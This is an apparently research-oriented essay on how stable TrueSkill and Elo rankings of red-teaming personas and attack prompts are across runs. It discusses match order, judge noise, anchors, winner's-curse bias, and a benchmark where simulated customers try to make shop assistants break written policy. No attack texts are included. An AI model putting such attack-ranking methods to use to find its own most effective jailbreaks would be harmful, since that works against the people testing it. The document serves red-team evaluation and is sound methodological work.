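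Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent runs produce the same TrueSkill ranking of red-teaming personas. The closest evidence comes from personas playing a board game, and the rest comes from rankings of language models, medical phrases and patients.

### What can change between runs

Rating drift is a change in a candidate's rating that isn't caused by a change in the candidate. Its six main causes are the order of the matches, the random choice of opponents, fresh samples from the attacker and the target, noise in the judge's verdicts, changes to the pool of candidates, and changes to the target.

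An ordinary second run changes the first four together, so it measures the total drift without showing where it came from. A researcher who has saved everything can separate the causes by redoing a little more each time:

| What the researcher redoes | What stays the same | Cause added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The rating calculation, with the matches shuffled | Verdicts, pairings, responses | Match order |
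| The verdicts | Pairings, responses | Judge noise |
| The pairings | Responses | Choice of opponents |
| The target's responses | Attack texts | Target's sampling |
| The attack texts | Persona descriptions | Attacker's sampling |

If the rankings agree well until the last step, each persona needs more attack texts, and extra judge votes would not help. If the pool or target changes, the new run measures something else.

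### Match order

Match order is the easiest cause of differences between runs to study, because existing results can be reordered without running new matches. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two players and ran Elo on the same results in different orders. When one player won at least 60% of matches, the ratings were stable. When the players were nearly equal, ratings from a single order often put the weaker one ahead. The average rating settled after about 100 orders, the minimum they recommend.

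The same pattern appeared in real votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude 1 won 59% of its decisive matches against Claude 2.1 and ranked higher at every setting. Two versions of GPT-4 split their matches 51 to 49, and which one ranked higher depended on K and the order of the matches.

Averaging ratings over many match orders removes only the variation caused by match order. In another simulation, player A beat B in 75% of matches, B beat C in 51%, and A and C never met. With K = 1 and 100 match orders, B's average rating was 1343 and C's was 1361, with standard errors of about half a point, so the averages were precise but wrongly ranked C above B. A K of 1 was too small for C's rating to follow B's down in the matches available, whatever the match order. With K = 16, B finished about 8 points ahead, close to the correct gap of 7.

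New matches could reverse the order of two closely matched players. If one player has a true win rate of 51% against another, the other will win more than half of a new set of 1,000 matches about a quarter of the time.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces Elo's sequential updates with a batch fit, so the order of matches no longer affects the ratings. If one player's rating is held fixed and there are enough results, the likelihood has at most one peak, so everyone who fits the same matches gets the same ratings.

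They compared this batch fit with Elo averaged over 1,000 orders, using 4,321 votes on 20 language models. The two rankings were similar but disagreed about some close pairs. For example, Elo put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, and the batch fit reversed them. They prefer the batch result because Koala had collected many wins against weak models and Vicuna had lost less often to strong ones. But Koala had won 10 of their 19 direct matches, and the gap between their ratings has a standard error of roughly 25 Elo points, given the total numbers of matches. A batch fit gives the same ranking each time it is run on the same votes, but a new set of votes could easily reverse the order again.

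Their full method also estimates how reliable each voter is, and this created a new way for runs to disagree. Reversing every model's strength and every voter's reliability fits the votes equally well. Five fits to the same data, from different random starting points, apparently produced one order twice and its exact reverse three times. Requiring the reliabilities to add up to 1 solved the problem. (The method's reported cut in inconsistency, to 30% of Elo's, comes from a test with deliberately corrupted votes and has nothing to do with match order.)

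TrueSkill ratings also depend on match order, mainly because the algorithm never recalculates earlier matches. If Ruth beats Helen in the opening round, when both are rated 25, Ruth gets credit for beating an average newcomer, and gets no more when Helen later climbs to 30. In a run of 49 matches at the default settings, the first result has about a quarter of the weight of the last. The tenth has about two-thirds, so the underweighting is largely confined to the opening rounds.

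To account for match order, Rabaey and colleagues ranked 42 medical phrases by running TrueSkill on the same verdicts in ten random orders and averaging the ratings. The rankings from different orders agreed closely when all the verdicts came from one language model. Rankings from different models agreed less well, so the choice of judge mattered more than the order of the matches.

They also repeated the ranking with half as many comparisons. Its rank correlation with the full version was 0.996 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones), and phrases' scores moved by 0.36 points on average. Few red-teaming tournaments would likely see such close agreement, because even the smaller version gave each phrase 820 matches, and the scores ranged widely, from 7 to 43 on TrueSkill's scale. The smaller set of comparisons was probably part of the larger one, in which case the two rankings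 also shared much of their evidence.

### Fifty personas in a board game

John Licato, Stephen Steinle and Brayden Hollis ran the closest thing to a repeated persona tournament in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* The game, PERIL, resembles Risk, in which players conquer a map with armies. A language model first rated 175,000 short persona descriptions on features such as strategic thinking and combat experience. The researchers then picked fifty that differed as much as possible, including a retired intelligence officer, a genealogist and a young child.

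The language model turns each persona into numerical weights for rules such as "attack if you have more units than the defender", and a program then picks moves at random, favouring those with higher weights. The researchers tried two ways of setting the weights. In the direct method, the model gives each rule a number from 0 to 100. In the questionnaire method, it answers personality questions as the persona would, and a fixed formula converts the answers into weights.

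Each run had 49 rounds of 25 two-player games, with random pairings in every round. For the main results, GPT-4o set the weights, and the researchers ran the tournament twice with each method. The two questionnaire runs had a rank correlation of 0.278 (p = 0.051), which narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, so the two rankings could be unrelated. The two direct runs agreed better, with a rank correlation of 0.524 (p < 0.001). Rankings from the two methods did not correlate significantly with each other.

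The rankings differed this much even though both runs apparently used the same players with the same weights. Only the pairings, the order of the games and the chance within each game seem to have changed. One passage of the paper describes the model setting weights at the start of each game, but the captions describe the weights as batches, and GPT-4o's were the only ones not generated twice.

PERIL is a board game played by fixed programs, with no target or judge. A red-teaming run would add variation from new attack texts, new responses and inconsistent verdicts, but it would lack PERIL's random battles and moves. The correlations therefore can't be used as estimates for red-teaming.

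Licato and colleagues find the low questionnaire figure counter-intuitive. They note that TrueSkill's ratings move less and less as games accumulate, and they suspect the order of the games. Too few games could explain the result without any special fault in TrueSkill. At the default settings, σ after 49 matches between equals is about 1.2. The top five personas in the first questionnaire run had these ratings:

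| Persona | TrueSkill μ |
|---|---|
| Geopolitical strategist | 28.08 |
| Government agency planning land use | 27.89 |
| College football player | 27.81 |
| Retired intelligence officer | 27.35 |
| Person afraid of throwing things away | 27.11 |

The ratings of the top five personas lie within one point of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in any one rating. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the chance that the strategist is really stronger than the fifth-placed persona is only about 72%. The strategist's lead over the last-placed persona, a laughing child rated 18.64, is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

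The same σ can be used to estimate roughly how well two runs should agree. The fifth-highest and fifth-lowest ratings suggest that most of the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5, or a variance of 2.3. Errors of 1.2 points contribute 1.4 of that variance, leaving 0.9 for real differences between personas. The expected correlation between runs is therefore 0.9/2.3, or about 0.4.

Both observed correlations are compatible with that figure. With fifty personas, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.52 for the questionnaire method and from 0.29 to 0.70 for the direct method. The difference between the methods could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15), so it is weak evidence that direct weights produce more stable rankings.

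The schedule wasted some games on repeat pairings. A run had 1,225 games, exactly enough for every pair of personas to meet once, but with random pairings a persona would meet only about 31 of its 49 possible opponents. A round robin would have used the same number of games and given every persona the same opponents in both runs.

Personas' ratings for strategic thinking correlated with their results at 0.49 and 0.40 in the two questionnaire runs. This alone would produce a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.40 = 0.20 between the runs, which is most of the observed 0.278. Most of the agreement between the two rankings therefore reflects something a reader could have guessed from the persona descriptions. The rankings from the direct runs agreed more closely, but strategic thinking explains little of that agreement, since its correlations with the results were only 0.08 and 0.05.

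The appendix lists the top five and bottom five personas for further pairs of runs, in which three smaller models set the weights. Eleven pairs are usable after excluding one that includes a duplicated table. On average, the two runs in a pair shared 1.5 of their top five personas and 3.1 of their bottom five, compared with 0.5 expected by chance in each case. The worst personas were further from the rest than the best personas were, so their places were easier to reproduce. No persona was in the top five in one run and the bottom five in the other.

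Generating new weights could reverse a persona's ranking. With Llama 3 and the direct method, a newly promoted major general came fifth in one run. After the model generated a second set of weights, the same persona came last in one run and third from last in the other. In ranking red-teaming personas, the equivalent of new weights is a new set of attack texts. Two runs that reuse the same texts can agree well but still provide little evidence about the persona behind those texts.

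### How many runs to average

Averaging several runs cancels some of the random error. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate how much more reliable a longer test would be, gives the expected gain. If two single runs correlate at ρ, the average of k runs has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here R is the correlation to expect between that average and the average of another k runs. Solving for k gives

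k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

For the questionnaire runs, a reliability of 0.8 needs 0.8 × 0.722 / (0.278 × 0.2) = 10.4 runs, which rounds up to 11.

| Method | Correlation between two runs | Runs for R = 0.8 | Runs for R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.278 | 11 | 24 |
| Direct | 0.524 | 4 | 9 |

Eleven runs would take 13,475 games, or 539 per persona. These estimates are rough because each rests on one pair of runs. For the direct method, the 95% interval corresponds to 2 to 10 runs. For the questionnaire method, as few as 4 runs could be enough, but the interval also includes a correlation of zero, at which no number of runs would be enough. The formula is also only approximate here, because psychologists devised it for scores, not ranks.

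A researcher planning a red-teaming tournament would do better to start with a pilot of three or four short runs and calculate ρ from every pair of runs. Each run should repeat everything the final claim is meant to cover. If the runs share attack texts, the formula counts any quirk in those texts as part of the persona's strength. A judge that always favors long answers also raises the agreement between runs, and averaging the runs does not remove this bias.

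If random error is the only problem, one long run is as good as several short ones with the same total number of matches. But separate runs let the researcher see how much their rankings disagree. They have another advantage with TrueSkill, because at the default settings a long run eventually stops improving.

### Why default TrueSkill ratings never settle

With the default τ of 0.083, TrueSkill adds τ² = 0.0069 to each candidate's variance before every match. The match then reduces the variance by σ⁴ × w/c². Early on, the reduction is much larger than the addition. As σ falls, the reduction shrinks quickly, until the two are equal:

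σ⁴ × w/c² = τ²

For two equal candidates, w is 0.64 and c² is about 36 at that stage, so σ⁴ = 0.0069 × 36/0.64 = 0.39 and σ = 0.79. The table compares this with τ = 0, when every match is between equals and none is drawn:

| Matches per candidate | σ with default τ | σ with τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 49 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

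The setting made almost no difference over the 49 rounds of the board game, so it can't explain why those runs disagreed. It matters a great deal in a longer tournament. Once σ reaches its floor, each win between equally rated opponents still moves both ratings by about 0.08 points, and a result loses half its influence after about 60 further matches. In two runs of 1,000 matches each, the final rankings would mostly reflect the last few hundred matches.

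The floor also depends on how often the software applies τ. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a program, Scorio, that widens σ between rounds instead of before every match. With ten matches per candidate in each round, the same τ would let σ fall to about 0.44. A published value of τ is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also says when the software applies it.

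### Consistent verdicts and repeatable rankings

It would be convenient to judge a ranking's stability from one run, without paying for a second. One candidate for such a test is the number of cycles in the judge's verdicts. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares the number of three-way cycles with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − cycles found / maximum possible cycles

A judge whose verdicts contain no cycles scores 1. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues show in *Can LLMs Rank?* why this score can't replace a second run. A judge that makes up a random order for each run and follows it consistently has no cycles, but its rankings from two runs are unrelated. A method can also return the same ranking every time even though the verdicts it uses contain many cycles.

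Three small language models compared people in pairs and decided who should have priority, using records of people seeking housing and of patients in an emergency department. Llama's verdicts were the most consistent, as measured by ζ, on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs on all four, although its verdicts were the least consistent on three of them. Choosing a judge by ζ alone would therefore have favored Llama over the model with the most repeatable rankings.

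The number of comparisons explains part of the difference between the two measures. In a simulation with 30 items, ζ stayed near 0.86 however many pairs the researchers sampled. Agreement between runs, measured with Kendall's rank correlation, was about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs and rose to 1 when each used all of them. It had to reach 1 because both runs drew on the same saved results, so their data were identical once they included every pair. With fresh verdicts, agreement would have stayed below 1.

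Pokharel and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample of 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons to cover all pairs. If ζ is high but runs disagree, the judge is consistent and the ranking needs more comparisons. That advice is sound. They also say that when ζ is low, no amount of extra data will fix the inconsistency. This is too strong as advice about rankings, since Qwen's rankings agreed well across runs despite its cycles. The claim also doesn't hold when cycles come from random errors on close pairs, because repeated votes on the same pair would reduce those errors.

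### Comparing ratings from separate pools

The drift discussed so far makes two runs of the same tournament disagree. If the candidates also change between runs, the raw ratings can't be compared, even when both runs are very precise.

Suppose Ruth finishes a March tournament at 1600 and a new persona, Priya, finishes a June tournament at 1550. If no candidate played in both, the match results fit equally well with Priya being much stronger or much weaker than Ruth, because a rating only measures strength relative to other candidates in the same pool.

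*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks language models by having them debate exam questions, favors TrueSkill over Bradley–Terry because its ratings of existing models shifted less when a new model joined. DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score, for example, rose from 1963 to 1981. But an 18-point rise does not change the ranking if every other model also rose by 18 points. TrueSkill ratings also shift less partly because the rating of a model with a small σ hardly moves, whether or not the new results justify a change. A better test is whether the gaps between existing models changed by more than their standard errors.

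Anchors are candidates that play in both tournaments without changing, which lets us put the two sets of ratings on one scale. Suppose three fixed attack prompts score 1400, 1500 and 1560 in March, and 1310, 1400 and 1470 in June. Their ratings fell by 90, 100 and 90 points because the June pool was stronger. Adding the average drop of 93 to Priya's June rating puts her at 1643 on the March scale, 43 points above Ruth.

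Linking the runs through anchors adds error. If every candidate played 100 decisive matches, each rating has a standard error of about 35 points, and the anchors' average shift between runs has a standard error of about 28. The 43-point lead then has a standard error of about 57, so the two personas can be compared, but the lead is too small to show which is stronger. More anchors, or more matches for each anchor, would reduce the linking error. The anchors should cover a range of strengths, because one that wins or loses every match provides little information about where the scale lies.

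A joint fit puts both tournaments on one scale in a single step. It combines all their matches in one Bradley–Terry model and treats each anchor as one player with one strength. This uses every result, gives more weight to anchors with more matches, and leaves only one constant to fix for the whole list. Rabaey and colleagues used a related approach when they placed new sentences by matching them against a finished ranking of phrases. The phrases served as fixed reference points, so even sentences that were never matched against each other ended up on one scale.

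Both methods assume that the anchors kept the same strengths relative to one another. If two of them drop by 90 points and the third by 300, no single shift will align the tournaments. The researcher should look for the reason before combining them. A likely reason is that the target was updated.

Some changes in the target don't affect the ratings. If an update makes every attack half as likely to succeed, side-by-side matches may still have the same winners, so the anchors' ratings would not change. Sending the anchor prompts to the new version and recording their success rates would reveal the difference. If candidates play against the target instead of each other, a joint fit can treat the old and new versions as separate opponents and use the anchors' results to estimate how much harder the new one is to beat.

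The anchors have to be fixed attack prompts for this purpose. With a persona, the attacker writes new text in each run, so a drop in the persona's rating could come from the attacker. To check whether the judge has changed, the researcher can save the old responses to the anchors and have the judge compare them again.

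## Which conclusions survive an unstable ranking?

A ranking that changes between runs can still be useful for choosing which prompts colleagues should read, since that use can tolerate many candidates being slightly out of place. But a claim that traders are riskier users than teachers requires the order to be right and to hold for personas that nobody tested.

### Shortlists and searches

Shortlisting for human review tolerates the most error. Suppose the true strengths of 50 candidates have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points and each candidate plays 50 decisive matches, which gives each rating a standard error of about 49 points. The ten top-rated candidates would include about seven of the ten strongest, and the top twenty would include nine or all ten. If the strengths had a standard deviation of only 50 points, the top twenty would still include about eight. Reading ten more responses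 is usually easier than running hundreds more matches.

The organiser should also add a few randomly chosen candidates from below the cutoff. If those are as harmful as the shortlist, the ranking isn't helping.

Choosing parents in a search tolerates ranking errors nearly as well, because later rounds can replace a bad parent. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how noise affects such a search. Language models rewrote their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 items that the search never used.

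With 16 test items, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on unused ones, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 items. The searches with 16 items still made real gains on question classification, of about 14 points, but those with 256 items gained 20 to 24. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve the final results.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. With the same budget, GEPA could try about ten times as many versions using a set of 16 items as it could using 256, and its real gains were about as large as with the larger set. But when GEPA started from its own best earlier program and used 16 items, its own scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, while the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Noisy scores can therefore guide a search well enough, but they can't show how much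 it achieved.

A version accepted because of a lucky score can also keep out better versions, which may fail to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with lock-in but don't prove it, and drawing new test items every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. A red-teaming archive that stores a response with each prompt could have the same problem. Generating a new response for each comparison would avoid it.

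### The best of fifty by luck

Naming the single worst prompt is much riskier, because the top of a ranking is where luck collects. Suppose 50 candidates are all equally strong and each plays 50 decisive matches. Their ratings will differ only by error, with a standard deviation of 49 points. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate will appear to lead the average by

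2.25 × 49 ≈ 110 Elo points

That lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 65%, in a pool where every candidate would really win half its matches.

Hu and Tang use a standard formula that also covers candidates that do differ. If s is the standard deviation of the true strengths and e is the standard error of a rating, the top candidate's lead is too large by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

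where κ is 2.25 for 50 candidates. With e = 49, the formula gives these leads over the average candidate:

| Standard deviation of true strengths | Top candidate's measured lead | Its real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0 |
| 50 | 158 | 80 |
| 100 | 251 | 202 |

Success rates show the same effect. If 50 prompts all succeed 35% of the time and each gets 50 attempts, the highest-scoring one will appear to succeed about 50% of the time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces the bias to using the same data to choose a prompt and to evaluate it, and recommends separate data for each.

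The winner therefore needs a retest on fresh trials. If all 50 candidates are equal, the winner should win only half of its new matches, whatever its first rating was. When Hu and Tang rescored the starting and current versions on 64 unused items, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points was still as large as a typical gain, so a small retest removes the bias but leaves the estimate imprecise.

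Detecting a real lead of 110 points takes about 80 decisive matches. But the real lead is probably smaller than the measured one, so the organiser should plan for a smaller gap, such as 80 points, which takes about 150 matches to detect.

Fresh trials need new responses and new verdicts, as well as new attack texts when testing a persona. Judging the old responses again would preserve the luck that produced them. Using the same judge preserves its biases, so people should check a sample of the retest. If the organiser retests five leaders and names the best, that choice again favours lucky results, though less than the original selection did. Among five equal candidates with 200 new matches each, the top one would still appear about 29 points above the average.

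### When two votes decide first place

First place can be uncertain even in a large tournament. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of matches whose removal would change the leader. Their method fits a Bradley–Terry model, estimates how much each match contributes to the gap between two players, removes the most influential matches and fits the model again. The second fit confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss others.

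Removing 2 of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models. In both votes, one of the two leaders had lost to a much lower-ranked model (43rd in one case, 45th in the other). Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. When models with overlapping confidence intervals were counted as tied, it took removing 29 votes to change which models shared first place.

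The ranking from MT-bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human verdicts, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain the difference, but a wider gap between the top two models could also explain it.

These are worst cases. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader of Chatbot Arena kept first place in 77% of trials, and the leaders of the other eight datasets kept it in every trial. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were almost tied, so their order meant little, but the near-tie doesn't cast doubt on their lead over models far below them.

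Upsets matter so much because a result's influence on the fit is proportional to how surprising it is. Suppose a candidate has played 50 matches, nearly all against equals. Removing one loss to an equal would raise its rating by about 7 points, while removing a loss in a match it had a 95% chance of winning would raise it by about 13. A single mistake by the judge could therefore swap two candidates with similar ratings. The method takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 matches, so an organiser can easily find the verdicts that decide first place and have a person read them.

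### Claims about a kind of user

A claim that one persona is more dangerous than another also depends on which tasks the personas tried. If a persona has r conversations on each of m tasks, the variance of its measured success rate is

(variance between tasks) / m + (variance from chance) / (m × r)

More conversations on the same tasks reduce only the second term. Suppose Marco succeeds 35% of the time on average, and his success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 350 conversations, his measured rate has a standard error of 11 points if they cover five tasks, 4 points if they cover fifty, and 2.5 points if every conversation has a different task. Giving Ruth the same tasks removes the error from some tasks being harder for both of them, but not the error from tasks that suit one of them better.

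A claim about a type of user also needs many personas. The two expert personas in PersonaTeaming differed by ten points against GPT-4o, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points among expert personas. If another type varied as much, comparing two personas of each type would have a standard error of about 7 points, no matter how many conversations each persona had. Detecting a real difference of ten points between the types would take about eight personas of each, and detecting a difference of five points would take about thirty. Averages over that many personas would also be safer to rely on than individual ranks, which correlated at only 0.28 and 0.52 between runs of the board game.

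The persona may not even stay the same during the experiment. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users an age and a sex, then put each one through two versions of an experience. In one experiment, the users read one of two opposing statements about border security. In two others, they talked to an assistant told to be positive or negative about a book or a film. The researchers then asked about traits the experience could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another.

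They measured the shift in the answers with

distance = ½ × Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|

where P₁(z) and P₀(z) are the shares of users who gave answer z in the two versions. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Most tests used 100 personas with 30 trials each, and those with Gemini 3 Flash used ten personas with five. Some distance appears by chance. For an evenly split yes-or-no trait, 30 trials per version give a distance of about 0.10 even when nothing has shifted.

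The answers shifted substantially in most of the experiments, although two of the six models changed very little in the film test. Lin and colleagues argue that a language model infers the details its instructions leave out, so a different experience leads it to infer a different person. Adding general facts such as region, income and education at first increased the shift for several models in the survey. Details closely related to the subject often reduced the shift, but not for every model.

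The study did not involve attacks, but red-teaming creates the same conditions. The attacking model may play a Ruth who understands finance when one chatbot answers her in technical language, and a more naive Ruth when another is chattier. A difference between the two chatbots' results would then come partly from the change in Ruth. To check for this, the organiser can ask the attacking model about Ruth's savings and investing experience in a separate copy of each finished conversation, then compare the answers between chatbots.

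Replacing "teacher" with "trader" in a description could also change the wealth and confidence in the model's portrayal, though Lin and colleagues did not test changes to the persona itself. If the claim is about traders as a group, the comparison should include such differences where they are realistic. If the claim is about the effect of the job alone, both descriptions should state the same savings and experience.

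### Why averages are steadier than ranks

Averages over many tasks can hold steady even when individual results change. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model play customers who try to get a shop's AI assistant to break its written policy. The main test had 153 tasks, with nine versions of each of 17 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customers, and the researchers repeated the test on three of the six assistants with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing them instead.

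The outcome was the same with both simulators on 77% to 85% of the tasks, so roughly a fifth of the individual results changed. The assistants' overall failure rates moved much less, and their order stayed the same:

| Assistant | Failure rate, GPT-5.6 Sol as customer | Failure rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 29.4% |
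| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 26.8% |

The averages moved less because many of the changes cancelled out. If a fifth of 153 tasks change outcome and each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically between five and six tasks, or 3.6 percentage points. Changes in other prompts' results don't cancel out a change in a single prompt's rank. That rank also depends on the gaps between the prompt and its neighbours, which shrink as the pool grows.

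The unchanged order is weaker evidence than it looks. Three assistants would keep the same order by chance one time in six, and most of the gaps between their rates are smaller than the 7 to 8 point margin of error on each rate. In addition, Hashemi Rad and colleagues ranked targets, not attackers.

An average is also stable only for the scenarios it covers, and a new set of scenarios could change the results far more than a second run on the same ones. In three repeat runs on about 90 of the tasks, the standard deviation of the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 for Gemini. But the average failure rate ranged from 0% to 92.6% between scenarios, and treating the scenarios as the random sample widened each assistant's margin of error to about 18 points. How hard a scenario was also depended on the assistant. Three open-weight models failed at least 89% of the tasks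 about returning goods too late, and the three proprietary ones failed none.

The averages also depend on which conversations were excluded and what counted as a failure. The researchers excluded eight conversations in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused to play the customer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played those customers, the assistants failed all eight tasks, so the exclusions had made the assistants look slightly safer. In more than half of all failures in the main test, the assistant broke no rule but didn't complete a permitted request that the customer made later. Including these failures makes sense for measuring reliable service, but a claim about danger should count policy breaches separately.

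### A procedure for a tournament

1. Write down the claim the tournament should support. Fix the definition of a win, the targets, the tasks and the judge before the first match.
2. Stop the search, remove near-duplicates and give every candidate the same starting rating. Include the plain, unaltered requests as a candidate.
3. Have people label a sample of responses from every kind of candidate, and check whether the judge's errors favour some candidates over others.
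4. Run three or four short pilot tournaments with fresh attack texts and responses. Use the spread of the ratings and the agreement between runs to set the number of matches. If the ratings are no more spread out than they would be with the candidates' names shuffled, report that the test found no difference.
5. Run the main tournament with an even schedule and many different tasks. Show the judge each pair of responses in both orders, and save every response, verdict, refusal and error.
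6. Fit all the results at once, with draws and without them. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks or scenarios.
7. Place candidates in groups where the data can't separate them. Find the few verdicts that decide the top places and have a person read them.
8. Retest the leaders on new tasks, with the number of attempts fixed in advance. Publish the success rates from the retest as the main result.
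9. For a claim about a type of user, repeat the comparison with many personas of each type, several targets and at least one other attacking model.

### What a report should disclose

- The versions and sampling settings of the attacker, target and judge, and the dates of the runs.
- The definition of a win, the rule for draws and the number of attempts in a match.
- How many candidates the search produced, and how the researchers chose the ones they ranked.
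- The number of decisive matches, draws, tasks and scenarios for each candidate.
- Every excluded match and the reason for excluding it, counted separately for each candidate.
- The rating formula and its settings, including K for Elo, and β, τ and the draw probability for TrueSkill.
- The gaps between ratings, with intervals, and how the researchers calculated them.
- The judge's error rates for each kind of candidate.
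- The rank correlation between complete runs, and anything those runs shared, such as attack texts.
- Separate results for each target, with success rates alongside the ratings.
- The full persona descriptions, and the results of any check on whether the personas changed during the conversations.
- The retest results next to the original ones, including those of leaders that did worse the second time.
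- A table of who met whom, on which task and with what result, which lets other researchers recalculate the ratings without seeing the attacks.
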